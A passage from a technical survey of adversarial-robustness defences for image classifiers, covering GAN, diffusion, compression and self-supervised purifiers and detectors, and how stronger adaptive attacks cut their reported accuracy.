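Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, avoid the search altogether. Their generator takes the attacked image itself as its input and returns a cleaned image in one pass. It trains on pairs, each made up of a clean image and an FGSM version of it, with the loss

0.7 × mean squared pixel difference from the clean image + 0.3 × GAN loss.

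The discriminator learns to distinguish originally clean images from those the generator has cleaned. The first term rewards the generator for producing the correct image, and the second for making it look natural.

The APE-GAN purifier raised accuracy from 22.2% to 73.6% on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.1, and from 27.1% to 59.9% on ImageNet at 8/255. All of these attacks were designed against the classifier alone. On clean images, the purifier lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on ImageNet. It also lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier that had trained on FGSM images, from 87.8% to 76.3% at ε = 0.1, although at larger values of ε the combination did better than the classifier by itself.

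A purifier that works in one pass is easy to attack because the attacker can compute its exact gradient without BPDA. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran their usual attack on the purifier and classifier together. For each test image, they chose a wrong class at random as the target, and the attack succeeded every time. The average ℓ2 change it needed was 6% larger than without the purifier on MNIST (2.17 against 2.04) and 67% larger on CIFAR-10 (0.72 against 0.43).

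They also found that the purifier failed because it made the damage worse. The attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the images cleaned by APE-GAN were 5.8 away. In the pictures, faint lines drawn by the attack came out darker after cleaning. The generator had trained only on FGSM changes, and its loss did not control what it did with other changes. The Neural Representation Purifier later kept the one-pass design but trained on attacks made without labels.

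### A generator whose range is a line

A toy generator shows what a perfect projection can remove. Let images have two pixels, u and v, and let G(z) = (z, 0), so the generator's range is the horizontal axis. The classifier returns class A if u + 4v is positive and class B otherwise. A clean image at (0.3, 0) scores 0.3 and belongs to class A.

Suppose an attacker lowers the second pixel by 0.1. The image moves across the line to (0.3, −0.1), its score drops to −0.1, and the undefended classifier returns B. The purifier minimises (z − 0.3)² + 0.1², which gives z = 0.3, and returns (0.3, 0), removing all of the adversarial change.

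Suppose the attacker moves the image along the line, to (−0.1, 0). The score is again −0.1. This image is already in the range, so the search finds z = −0.1 at a distance of zero and returns the image unchanged. The classifier labels it B. A detector that rejects inputs far from the range also accepts the image.

The purifier still forces the attacker to make a larger change. The shortest change that fools the bare classifier has a length of about 0.07, while an attacker confined to the line needs 0.3. If the attacker were limited to changes of length 0.2, the purifier would protect this image. The protection from projection therefore depends on how far away the class boundary is along the range, and the purifier does not move that boundary.

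The same reasoning applies to larger images. The range of a smooth generator is nearly flat close to any one image, like a 100-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space. A random change keeps about √(100/3,072) = 18% of its length after projection onto that subspace. This makes a purifier look excellent against noise, and probably also against attacks computed without the purifier. But an attacker who knows the generator can choose a change that lies entirely inside the subspace, and projection then keeps all of it.

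If the classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction, confining the attack to the subspace would require an ℓ2 change about 5.5 times as large (1/0.18). In practice the required change should be smaller, because natural images differ mainly along the manifold and a classifier must be sensitive in those directions to distinguish them.

### Attacks inside the generator's range

Athalye and colleagues measured on MNIST how much more an attacker must change an image to get past this defence. They searched over z for an image G(z) that was close to the original but misclassified, using 50,000 gradient steps per image. The search always succeeded, and the average change was only 1.46 times as large as the one needed without a defence. Because the generator can produce these images exactly, a perfect projection would have passed them all to the classifier unaltered.

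The real Defense-GAN resisted them because its projection is imperfect. Its search stops near the attacked image but not exactly on it, which often restored the right answer. BPDA worked better, but still left 55% accuracy. The same technique damaged PixelDefend far more. PixelDefend is a purifier based on a generative model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031 fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. When Athalye's group put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier, it added no robustness.

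In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, revised 2019), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues completed the attack on Defense-GAN. They also searched over z, but at every step they added 100 samples of random noise to G(z) and averaged the classifier's loss over them, a use of EOT. The resulting image lies in the middle of a small region that the classifier gets wrong, so it still fools the classifier when Defense-GAN's search ends slightly off target. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the attack reduced accuracy to 3% with the 20,000-step search that Athalye's group had used, and to 5% with the original 200 steps.

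These tests allowed large changes to the images. Both groups divide the ℓ2 length of the change by the number of pixels, so their limit of about 0.0051 amounts to a total ℓ2 change of 0.0051 × 784 = 4.0. Fooling the undefended classifier took an average change of only 1.45. The results refute the claim of near-perfect accuracy against an attack with no limit, but they don't show how much accuracy Defense-GAN would keep under a limit of, say, 1.5.

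### Training on pairs of generated images

Jalal and colleagues then used the generator to strengthen the classifier itself. Their training attack searches for two generator inputs, z and z′, whose images are close together but produce different classifier outputs. They then train the classifier to give similar outputs for both images.

Such pairs are relevant to real images because of a simple bound. Suppose that a purifier rejects any input further than η from the generator's range, and that the attacker can move an image by at most ε. A clean image and its attacked version are then each within η of their reconstructions, so the two reconstructions are at most

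η + ε + η = 2η + ε

apart. If the classifier gives the same answer to any two generated images that close, no attack within the budget can change the system's answer, even if the purifier's search is poor. With η = 1 and ε = 1.5, the distance to cover is 3.5. With a worse generator and η = 3, it is 7.5, which may include pairs that really do belong to different classes. The paper names the need for a good generator as the method's main limitation.

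The MNIST experiment departed from this scheme by putting no purifier in front of the final classifier. The bound does not cover this classifier, because it may classify an image and its reconstruction differently. The experiment also replaced the GAN with the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it. Training started from a PGD-trained classifier and alternated about ten times between one update on 50 generated pairs and five epochs of PGD training. Using too many generated pairs could make the classifier fit the generator's flaws and drop to chance accuracy.

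| Training | 40-step PGD, ℓ2 limit 1.5 | 40-step PGD, ℓ2 limit 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.9% | 76.1% |
| TRADES | 91.9% | 69.6% |
| PGD with generated pairs | 96.3% | 95.2% |

The result in the last row looks too good. Increasing the attacker's budget by two-thirds lowered the new classifier's accuracy by one point, compared with 14 and 22 points for the other two. A larger budget that hardly helps the attacker is a common sign of gradient masking, and the paper's longest attack on this classifier was 100 steps of PGD. The 96.3% should be checked with Square Attack or AutoAttack before anyone relies on it.

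For gender recognition in CelebA photographs, the training reduced the share of generated face pairs that received conflicting answers from 57% to 22%. This figure measures agreement between generated faces, not robust accuracy on real photographs.

### Images made by a generator from the start

An attacker can also use a generator to create the whole image, rather than altering a real one, by searching for an input z whose image people see as one class and the classifier labels as another. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes several such attacks. The resulting images are called unrestricted adversarial examples because no norm limits them.

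The survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) points out that these images may defeat Defense-GAN, since they contain no separate perturbation for it to remove. In the extreme case, shown by the toy example, the attacker uses the defender's own generator, so the image is already in that generator's range and a perfect projection returns it unchanged. If the attacker uses a different generator, the outcome depends on how much the two generators' ranges overlap.

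Robust accuracy cannot measure this threat, because it counts errors on images within a set distance of a clean image, and this attack doesn't start from a clean image. An evaluator would need people to say what each generated image shows. A system that accepts uploads from strangers is exposed to this attack even if its robust accuracy at 8/255 is high.

### Reconstruction errors, missing modes and delay

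A GAN purifier also introduces errors when there is no attack. In theory, a classifier should do equally well whether it is trained on original images or on the generator's reconstructions. On clean MNIST digits the difference was small, with 97.1% accuracy for the classifier trained on originals and 98.6% for the one trained on reconstructions. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 83.7% and 91.5%, so the reconstructed clothing images evidently differed from the originals. Adding the purifier to an existing classifier without retraining it gives the lower accuracy. Samangouei and colleagues did not claim results for CIFAR-10, whose images are much more varied.

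Mode collapse causes errors that a longer search cannot correct. If the generator never produces sandals with high heels, the closest image it can produce to one may be an ankle boot, and the classifier will then label the sandal as a boot. Such errors would fall mainly on unusual images, so average accuracy over the test set can hide them. A builder should check clean accuracy for each class and for any rare groups that matter.

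The search also takes time. With 200 steps and ten restarts, Samangouei's group needed roughly 0.7 seconds to process one small greyscale image on their graphics card. The 20,000-step version would take over a minute on the same card. APE-GAN avoids this delay because it needs only one pass, but it is easier to attack.

### Diffusion purifiers

Most newer purifiers use diffusion models instead of GANs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 purifiers, including simple blurring filters. Only two, Defense-GAN and APE-GAN, are based on GANs. Of the 12 published since 2022, 11 use diffusion models.

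A diffusion purifier such as DiffPure (2022), which adds noise to the input and then removes it, does not need to find a latent vector z for the image. Diffusion models also usually cover more of the variety in a data set than GANs do. The designer has to choose enough noise to remove the adversarial change, but not so much that it destroys the image's content.

Adding noise alone would not hide an attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel is almost ten times the largest change allowed at 8/255. But on a linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, the attack still moves the score about 5.8 times as far as the noise typically does (0.031 × √3,072 / 0.3), because the noise mostly cancels out while the attacker's changes all move the score in the same direction. Any protection has to come from the denoising, which replaces fine detail with detail that is likely under the model.

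The published robustness of diffusion purifiers has fallen as attacks have improved. Du and colleagues found that attacking one purifier on CIFAR-10 with exact gradients left less than half the accuracy that BPDA had left. For ImageNet, Räber and colleagues quote accuracies of 38.7% for DiffPure and 42.2% for a successor under a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255, compared with 33.2% and 28.0% for two older adversarially trained networks. The successor's designers tested it only with the attack they had used to break DiffPure. When Räber and colleagues attacked the successor at 8/255 in a small test, its accuracy fell to about 20%.

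Diffusion purifiers are also slow. The successor took over an hour to process 100 images on a recent graphics card, or more than 36 seconds each. This is too slow for most live systems, and it means thorough testing takes a lot of computing time.

### Realistic compression

Compressing an image and rebuilding it is a much faster way to discard fine detail. Räber and colleagues tested models trained for realism, which means that the rebuilt images as a group resemble natural ones. If the exact texture of a tree's leaves is lost, such a model fills in a plausible texture, while a low-realism model leaves a blur. CRDR, one of the realistic models, takes 1.5 seconds to process 100 images.

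Realism made the attacker's task harder in every pair of models compared. In one pair, the realistic model, HiFiC, was trained with a GAN loss. Under the best attack on ImageNet at 4/255, a classifier whose inputs first passed through HiFiC kept 11.8% accuracy, compared with 1.0% for Hyperprior, HiFiC's low-realism counterpart. The GAN loss is not the only difference between the two models, and 11.8% is still very low.

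CRDR allows a more controlled comparison because one network can run at either setting. The next table shows its accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images as the number of attack steps increases beyond the default ten.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
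| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

High realism still gives better accuracy than low realism under the longer attack, but most of the robustness at 8/255 disappears. Part of the advantage comes from better accuracy on clean images, which is 62.0% with high realism and 46.1% with low. Among the images each setting classifies correctly when clean, about 31% remain correct with high realism after the 400-step attack at 4/255, compared with 17% with low. Realistic reconstructions therefore seem harder to attack, and clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the advantage.

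Räber's group took gradient masking seriously as a possible explanation because Hyperprior clearly shows it. With Hyperprior in front of it, the classifier kept 79% accuracy at 8/255 under a 400-step attack, and replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers made no difference. When the attack instead used the gradient of a small network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 0.02%. For CRDR, the true gradient was usually about as effective as any substitute. CRDR's loss surface is much rougher than the bare classifier's, so some masking is likely. But the surface is equally rough at both settings, so masking does not explain the difference between them.

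The most useful finding for builders may be that a purifier can make a robust classifier less accurate. Räber and colleagues put the realistic version of CRDR in front of eleven leading adversarially trained classifiers, and it lowered the accuracy of all of them. Earlier, Athalye's group had found no benefit from adding PixelDefend, and APE-GAN had made an FGSM-trained classifier worse on CIFAR-10 at the smallest budget tested. A purifier should therefore be tested in front of a robust classifier, since it is easy to improve on an undefended one.

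### Attacks that transfer between purifiers

Keeping the purifier secret offers less protection than its owner might expect. MagNet, a 2017 purifier that cleans images with autoencoders, was claimed to be secure only against attackers who do not know the autoencoders' weights. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own and made adversarial images to fool them. Those images also fooled the real MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

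Wang, Zheng and their co-authors found that attacks also transfer between purifiers of different designs. They prepared images on one public diffusion purifier, using ordinary PGD with averaged gradients, and tested them on eight others without querying those systems or using their gradients. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the images caused errors 80.4% of the time on average. They counted only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack, so mistakes on clean images did not inflate the figure.

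Three of the eight targets, two smoothing filters and JPEG compression, are simple and probably raised the average. But even if the attack had succeeded every time on those three, a plain average of 80.4% would require about 69% on the five diffusion purifiers. Attacks developed on weak purifiers worked poorly against diffusion purifiers, so the attacker needs a good model to practise on. The attacker also had access to the classifier, since every system used the same one. A defender whose classifier was also private would be harder to attack than these figures suggest.

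The result also counts against switching at random between several purifiers, because one image can defeat most of them. None of the eight targets uses a GAN, so the evidence for GAN purifiers is indirect. Anyone relying on a secret generator would still have to test it against the method that broke MagNet, with the attacker training a similar generator on similar images.

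## Cleaning and detecting with a self-supervised loss at test time

A pretext loss lets the defender judge an image without the generator a GAN purifier needs, which must be able to reproduce every kind of natural image. If the classifier and a pretext head share an encoder, an attack that shifts the features far enough to change the predicted class will usually make the pretext task harder too, even though the attacker didn't target that task. The defender can compute the pretext loss without knowing the image's class. The purifier then alters the pixels to reduce this loss, in the hope that the classification loss also falls.

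### How SOAP purifies an image

Shi and colleagues built SOAP (Self-supervised Online Adversarial Purification) on this idea. They train the encoder and both heads together on images with random noise added, without using adversarial inputs. The noise prepares the classifier for the small errors that purification leaves in an image.

At prediction time the weights stay fixed. For a CIFAR-10 image x, the purifier does the following:

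1. It starts with a correction δ of zero.
2. It computes the pretext loss of x + δ and the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels.
3. It moves every pixel by 4/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, δ ← δ − (4/255) × sign(gradient).
4. It clips δ to a purification budget and the pixels to their valid range.
5. After five such steps, it passes x + δ to the classifier.

The purification budget should roughly match the attacker's budget, which the defender doesn't know. Shi's group found that the average pretext loss stops falling when the purification budget is about the size of the attack, or slightly larger. SOAP therefore tries a range of budgets on each image and keeps the smallest one that gives the lowest loss. A few large steps worked better than many small ones, which could get stuck close to the attacked image.

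The pretext task must respond to small changes in any pixel, which required some adjustments. For label consistency, two random crops might both leave out the same part of the image, so SOAP compares the whole image with a copy that is flipped and cropped in a fixed way. For rotation, the usual cross-entropy loss resulted in too small a purification budget. Using squared error on the predicted probabilities made the task harder and gave better results. On MNIST, where neither task makes sense, SOAP uses reconstruction.

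The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for the label-consistency version, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Network and defence | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 74.2% | 47.4% | 42.1% |
| ResNet-18, SOAP training without purification | 86.4% | 22.8% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-18, SOAP | 84.1% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Wide network, adversarial training | 85.9% | 51.6% | 41.5% |
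| Wide network, SOAP training without purification | 93.4% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Wide network, SOAP | 91.9% | 64.8% | 53.6% |

SOAP seemed to beat adversarial training by about 10 points under PGD while keeping better clean accuracy and needing less computation to train. Joint training alone left almost no robustness to PGD, so the apparent gain came from the purifier. On MNIST, SOAP did worse than adversarial training under PGD with a convolutional network (84.9% against 93.2%) but better with a small fully connected network (61.9% against 57.1%).

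These attacks targeted the classifier without its purifier, so they say little about an attacker who knows the whole system. On ResNet-18, one-step FGSM also did slightly more damage than 20-step PGD, which is a warning sign. Shi's group did test an attacker who knows the pretext task, by maximising

classification loss − β × pretext loss.

The subtraction favours images that the classifier mislabels but that keep the pretext loss low. Raising β above zero increased SOAP's accuracy with reconstruction and label consistency, and made little difference with rotation. Shi et al. concluded that knowing the defence gave the attacker no straightforward advantage, but their attack did not account for how the purifier would change the image.

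### Reversing attacks with a contrastive loss

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, applied the same idea to adversarially trained classifiers. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a two-layer network on its features with a contrastive loss, using only clean images. At prediction time, the purifier makes four random views of the image, treats them as positive pairs and takes negatives from other images. It then runs 40 PGD steps to lower the contrastive loss, with a perturbation budget twice the attacker's.

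On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 34.4%. The gains on robust networks were smaller. For a network trained with extra unlabelled images, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.6% under PGD, from 60.9% to 63.8% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and from 60.2% to 67.8% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet at 4/255, the gain was about 3 points.

The AutoAttack result is odd, because the strongest attack on the bare classifier became the weakest one on the defended system. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) found that this happens because the AutoAttack software, by default, returns the original image if the attack fails or if the classifier was already wrong. If the bare classifier gets 90% of clean images right and 60% right under attack, AutoAttack has altered only about 30% of the images,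 and the purifier receives the other 70% clean.

Mao and his co-authors also present a theorem that restoring the correct pretext answer raises an upper bound on accuracy, but this doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. The theorem also assumes that the correct pretext answer adds information about the class, yet in a contrastive task that answer is the same for every image, namely that its own views belong together.

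Mao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence, using the same kind of joint loss as SOAP's, with a weight λ on the pretext loss. On one classifier, purification raised accuracy from 52.4% to 54.6% at λ = 0. At λ = 4 the gain disappeared, but the attack was so much weaker that accuracy was 60.8% with or without purification. They call this a "lose-lose" situation for the attacker, who either ignores the defence and has some attacks fail because of it, or accounts for it and weakens the attack.

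### What remained after stronger attacks

Croce's group re-evaluated nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure on each input. They gave the attacker full access to the classifier, any additional networks and the purification procedure, but not to the random numbers drawn at prediction time. For each defence they also tested the static model, the same classifier without the adaptive step, and compared running times. No single attack worked best against every defence, so they adapted Auto-PGD, BPDA, gradient averaging and transfer attacks to each design.

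Croce and colleagues attacked SOAP with a variant of BPDA that averages the classifier's gradients at all the intermediate images, whereas plain BPDA would use only the gradient at the final purified image. Averaging pushes the whole purification path towards a wrong class. After 1,000 iterations, SOAP's accuracy on 1,000 test images was 3.7%.

With the contrastive purifier, the defended system kept 63.9% accuracy against Auto-PGD attacks transferred from the static model, close to the lowest figure in the original paper. Attacking the full system with BPDA and 16 averaged gradients per step reduced accuracy to 58.4%, below the static model's 59.4%. Croce's group had to use batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened the purifier, but their transfer attacks gave almost the same results as in the original paper.

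They also found that the released code took its negatives from other attacked images in the same batch. When they used separate negatives that the attacker could not see, the purifier did no better than the static model, even under a transfer attack. A developer who processes images one at a time should therefore not expect the gains reported in the original paper.

The next table covers the seven defences that alter the input. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

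| Defence | What it does to the input | Originally reported | Re-evaluated | Static model | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | Lowers the label-consistency loss | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Contrastive reversal | Lowers a contrastive loss | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | Removes noise with an energy-based model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Hedge defence | Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
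| AID-Purifier | Makes a discriminator rate the input as clean | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| ATLD+ | Takes one step to make a discriminator rate the input as clean | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |

None of the four purifiers placed in front of a robust classifier improved on it. The other three improved a weak classifier, but left it well below what adversarial training achieves. The table shows that the reported gains from contrastive reversal and the hedge defence depended on the attack. It doesn't prove that either does harm, because a difference of one or two points could be chance.

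The anti-adversary defence shows that a test-time loss can make a classifier appear more robust without changing any of its decisions. The defence raises the classifier's confidence in the class it has already chosen. This flattens the loss, so attacks that rely on gradients or confidence scores make less progress. RayS, a query attack that uses only the predicted label, gave the same result, 66.6%, with and without the defence.

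If a classifier takes 2 milliseconds per image, a 518-fold increase brings that to about one second. Shi's group had described the added computation as practically negligible for a single image.

### Why a low pretext loss does not guarantee the right class

A simple model shows what the joint-loss tests missed. Suppose that, near one image, the classification loss is linear in the input, with gradient g, and the pretext loss changes only along a direction a. Let c be the cosine of the angle between g and a. Without a purifier, an attack of ℓ2 length ε along g raises the classification loss by ε‖g‖.

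The purifier removes the part of the change that lies along a. An attacker who ignores the purifier is left with

(1 − c²) × ε‖g‖.

An attacker who knows about it moves only at right angles to a. The pretext loss then stays at its clean value, the purifier has nothing to correct, and the effect is

√(1 − c²) × ε‖g‖.

With c = 0.8, the first attacker, who ignores the purifier, keeps 36% of the original effect, while the second, who accounts for it, keeps 60%. Knowing about the purifier therefore helps, even though the second attacker has less effect than on a bare classifier, as Mao's group argued. The same formulas hold if the pretext loss responds to many directions, with c² as the share of the gradient's squared length that falls within them. To remove 90% of the effect, a purifier needs c² = 0.9 against the first attacker and 0.99 against the second.

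In this model a joint loss should help the attacker, but it didn't in the experiments, probably because it rewards lowering the pretext loss without limit. Mao and colleagues first required the pretext loss to be no higher than on clean images, but the loss they optimised kept rewarding reductions below that level. An attacker following it uses part of the perturbation budget to make the image unusually easy for the pretext head, and such an image is probably easier to classify too. The successful attacks had no pretext term. They followed the classification loss at the purified images, so they lowered the pretext loss only if that helped the attack.

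### Repair with a masked autoencoder

Tsai, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder*, argue that rotation and contrastive tasks discard too much of the image to detect attacks reliably. Their method, DRAM, uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. They train it on about a million clean ImageNet images. It shares no features with the classifier, so the repair works only if the attack also disturbs the reconstruction.

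The repair step also runs PGD on the pixels, but to lower the reconstruction loss. The results below are for two ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet.

| Attack | Standard classifier | With DRAM | Robust classifier | With DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.0% | 21.3% | 20.4% | 23.2% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.8% | 41.8% | 40.8% | 43.8% |
| AutoAttack | 0.1% | 22.4% | 16.1% | 24.8% |

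On the standard classifier, repair with a contrastive or rotation loss reached only 1.9% and 1.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so the masked autoencoder was clearly the best of the three against these attacks. On the robust classifier, repair mostly added 2 to 4 points. AutoAttack was again the exception. Repair added almost 9 points, and the resulting accuracy was higher than under PGD, possibly because the software returned unaltered images here too.

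Tsai and colleagues tested DRAM against an attacker who knew about the defence and optimised the joint loss, a year after Croce's group showed that such tests could miss successful attacks. Accuracy rose as the weight on the reconstruction loss increased, as Mao's group had also found. The attacker did not optimise through the repair step, so all the accuracy figures with DRAM are best read as upper limits.

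### Detecting attacks with self-supervised features

A high pretext loss can also help detect adversarial images. DRAM uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the reconstruction losses of incoming images with those of clean images. The test needs several loss values from each group. If the incoming values come from different images, the test doesn't identify which images are adversarial.

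Tsai's group set the false-alarm rate at 20% for every detector. Averaged over eight attacks, DRAM detected about 82% of attacked images, compared with 74% for a rotation loss and 52% for a contrastive loss. It detected 91% of PGD images at 8/255, but only 59% and 57% of images from the two ℓ2 attacks. A simpler detector, which adds noise to the image and checks how much the classifier's output changes, detected 63% of images from the second ℓ2 attack.

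A false-alarm rate of 20% is too high for most uses. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, the detector correctly flags about 82 of every 100,000 images and wrongly flags about 20,000, so fewer than one alarm in 200 is genuine.

Li, Angelov and Suri (2024), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection*, detect attacks from an image's features instead of a reconstruction error. They train an encoder on 50,000 unlabelled ImageNet images, none of them attacked. One contrastive loss brings two versions of an image together, and another pulls each image towards a prototype, a representative example of its cluster. A third separates images that share a prototype. Li's group expects an attack to move an image's features away from the prototypes of its true class.

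They report the shares of clean and attacked images that the detector identifies correctly, instead of fixing a false-alarm rate in advance. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, it correctly identifies 86.8% of attacked images and 93.8% of clean ones, which implies a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. On CIFAR-10, it detects 89.0% of attacked images with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. With features from DINOv2, a much larger public encoder, it correctly identifies 82.8% of attacked images and 92.5% of clean ones on ImageNet-R.

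The detector also worked well on new data. When Li and colleagues trained it on ImageNet-R and tested it on CIFAR-10, detection of attacked images fell from 87.9% to 85.7%, while the best supervised detector in the comparison fell from 85.2% to 76.9%. This is an advantage for builders who can't collect labelled attacks from every setting.

All of these figures come from seven standard attacks on a classifier, none of which tried to evade the detector. An attacker who knows the detector has to fool the classifier and keep the detection score below the alarm threshold. A joint loss is appropriate for this, as long as the attack stops lowering the detection score once it falls below the threshold. Reducing false alarms makes evasion easier, because a threshold that lets 99% of clean images through leaves the attacker more room than one that lets through 80%. A self-supervised detector needs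 a test like the staged attack by Tramèr's group before its detection rate can count as evidence that it works against an attacker who knows about it.

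## Purifiers that combine self-supervision and a GAN

SOAP and similar purifiers lower a self-supervised loss separately for every image, which takes many gradient steps at prediction time. A network can also learn the repair in advance and clean each image in a single pass, as APE-GAN does. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) trained such a network, the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP), with both a self-supervised loss and a GAN loss in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*. Several other groups have since attacked NRP or compared their own defences with it.

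The aim was to build one purifier that could protect many models. Adversarial training protects only the network being trained, so making a classifier robust does not protect an object detector. It also lowers accuracy on clean images. Naseer and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76% to 64% after adversarial training with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. A separate purifier can be placed in front of any vision model without retraining that model.

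### Attacks made without labels

APE-GAN learned from FGSM images, which require the class of every training image. NRP learns from an attack on features instead. Let F(x) be the output of a middle layer of VGG-16, an image network pre-trained on ImageNet, whose weights stay fixed. The attack looks for the altered image x′ that solves

maximise d(F(x), F(x′)) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between two sets of features. It begins by adding random noise, because the distance gives no direction to follow while the two images are identical. It then proceeds like PGD.

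Naseer's group based the choice of features on a small experiment with two iterative attacks. As the number of steps grew, one attack kept distorting a separate network's features and fooling it, while the other distorted them less and fooled the network less often. The group therefore maximised the distortion directly. Attacks based on VGG features transferred better than those based on features from two other networks.

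The resulting attack is strong for one that uses no labels. Images made on VGG-16 at 16/255 lowered another ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 100% to 14.1% on a standard set of test images, and cut an object detector's mean average precision, the usual score for detection, from 53.8 to 5.2. The purifier's training images need no labels, but the method still depends on labelled data because VGG-16 learned its features from ImageNet's class labels.

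### One training update

Write P for the purifier and C for the critic, which is the discriminator of the GAN. One update works as follows:

1. The training program takes a batch of clean crops x, each 128 by 128 pixels.
2. It runs the feature attack on VGG-16 to get x′.
3. The purifier produces the cleaned crops P(x′).
4. The program computes the total loss and updates the purifier's weights to lower it.
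5. It updates the critic to tell the clean crops x from the cleaned crops P(x′).

The total loss in step 4 is

1 × feature loss + 0.01 × pixel loss + 0.005 × GAN loss,

with

feature loss = mean absolute difference between F(x) and F(P(x′)),

pixel loss = ‖P(x′) − x‖₂,

GAN loss = −log σ(C(P(x′)) − C(x)).

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns a number into a probability. This GAN loss is relativistic, meaning it depends on the critic's score for the cleaned crop relative to its score for the clean one. An ordinary GAN loss would use only the cleaned crop's score.

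As an example with invented values, suppose the critic gives a clean crop a score of 2 and its cleaned version −1. The difference is −3, σ(−3) is 0.047, and the GAN loss is 3.05. Suppose also that the features differ by 0.3 on average and each pixel value by 0.02. A crop has 49,152 pixel values, so the pixel loss is 0.02 × √49,152 = 4.4. After weighting, the feature, pixel and GAN losses are 0.30, 0.044 and 0.015. At these weights, the feature loss makes up most of the total and the GAN loss about 4%, though a small share of the loss can still have a visible effect on the image.

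Naseer and colleagues use the feature and pixel losses to restore the image's content and style, and the GAN loss to restore its texture. They added the critic to keep accuracy high on clean images, so even they justify the GAN loss mainly in terms of image detail.

Training the purifier took 25,000 unlabelled photographs of everyday scenes from MS-COCO and 28 hours on four graphics cards. The adversarially trained ImageNet network used for comparison took 1.3 million labelled images and 52 hours on 128 cards, about 59 times as many card-hours.

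The design's main weakness is in step 2. The attack targets only VGG-16, so the purifier never trains on images meant to survive cleaning. Naseer's group describe the method as adversarial training, but in standard adversarial training the attack targets the network being trained.

### Results against attackers who ignore the purifier

The main test uses transfer attacks on an ImageNet classifier that had already gone through a form of adversarial training. The attacker has no access to this classifier or the purifier, and uses other networks to prepare images with perturbations of up to 16/255. The strongest attack targets four networks at once, and resizes and shifts the images while computing gradients so that the perturbations also work on other networks.

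This attack succeeded 31.9% of the time against NRP. The paper's summary compares this with 82.6% for the previous state of the art, but that figure is for HGD, a denoiser guided by a classifier's high-level features. In the same test, the attack succeeded less often against APE-GAN, at 74.5%. NRP's result is still a large improvement over that fairer baseline.

NRP also seems to have worked better than no purifier. Attacks prepared on a single network, ResNet-152, succeeded 17.8% of the time with NRP and, according to a separate table, 47.7% of the time against the undefended classifier. With the seven earlier defences, they succeeded 50.4% to 63.9% of the time, so if the tables used the same settings, all seven made this classifier easier to fool.

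The next table shows how well the same purifier, without retraining, protected models for other tasks. The perturbations come from a network trained to attack a different classifier, again at 16/255. Scores are accuracy for classification and mean average precision for the other two tasks.

| Task | Clean, no purifier | Clean, NRP | Attacked, no purifier | Attacked, NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 97.8% | 95.6% | 30.9% | 96.0% |
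| Object detection | 59.9 | 54.4 | 8.1 | 50.3 |
| Segmentation | 56.8 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 47.3 |

Against this attack, NRP removed nearly all of the damage to classification and most of the damage to the other tasks. It also lowered the detection and segmentation scores on clean images by 5.5 points, a loss that would affect every user whether or not anyone attacks the system.

### Attackers who know about the purifier

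Naseer and colleagues ran two tests with a better-informed attacker. In the first, the attacker knows NRP's training data and method but not its weights. The attacker trains a similar purifier, places it in front of ResNet-152, uses BPDA to craft adversarial images against the pair, and sends them to the real system. The researchers tried this with two purifier architectures.

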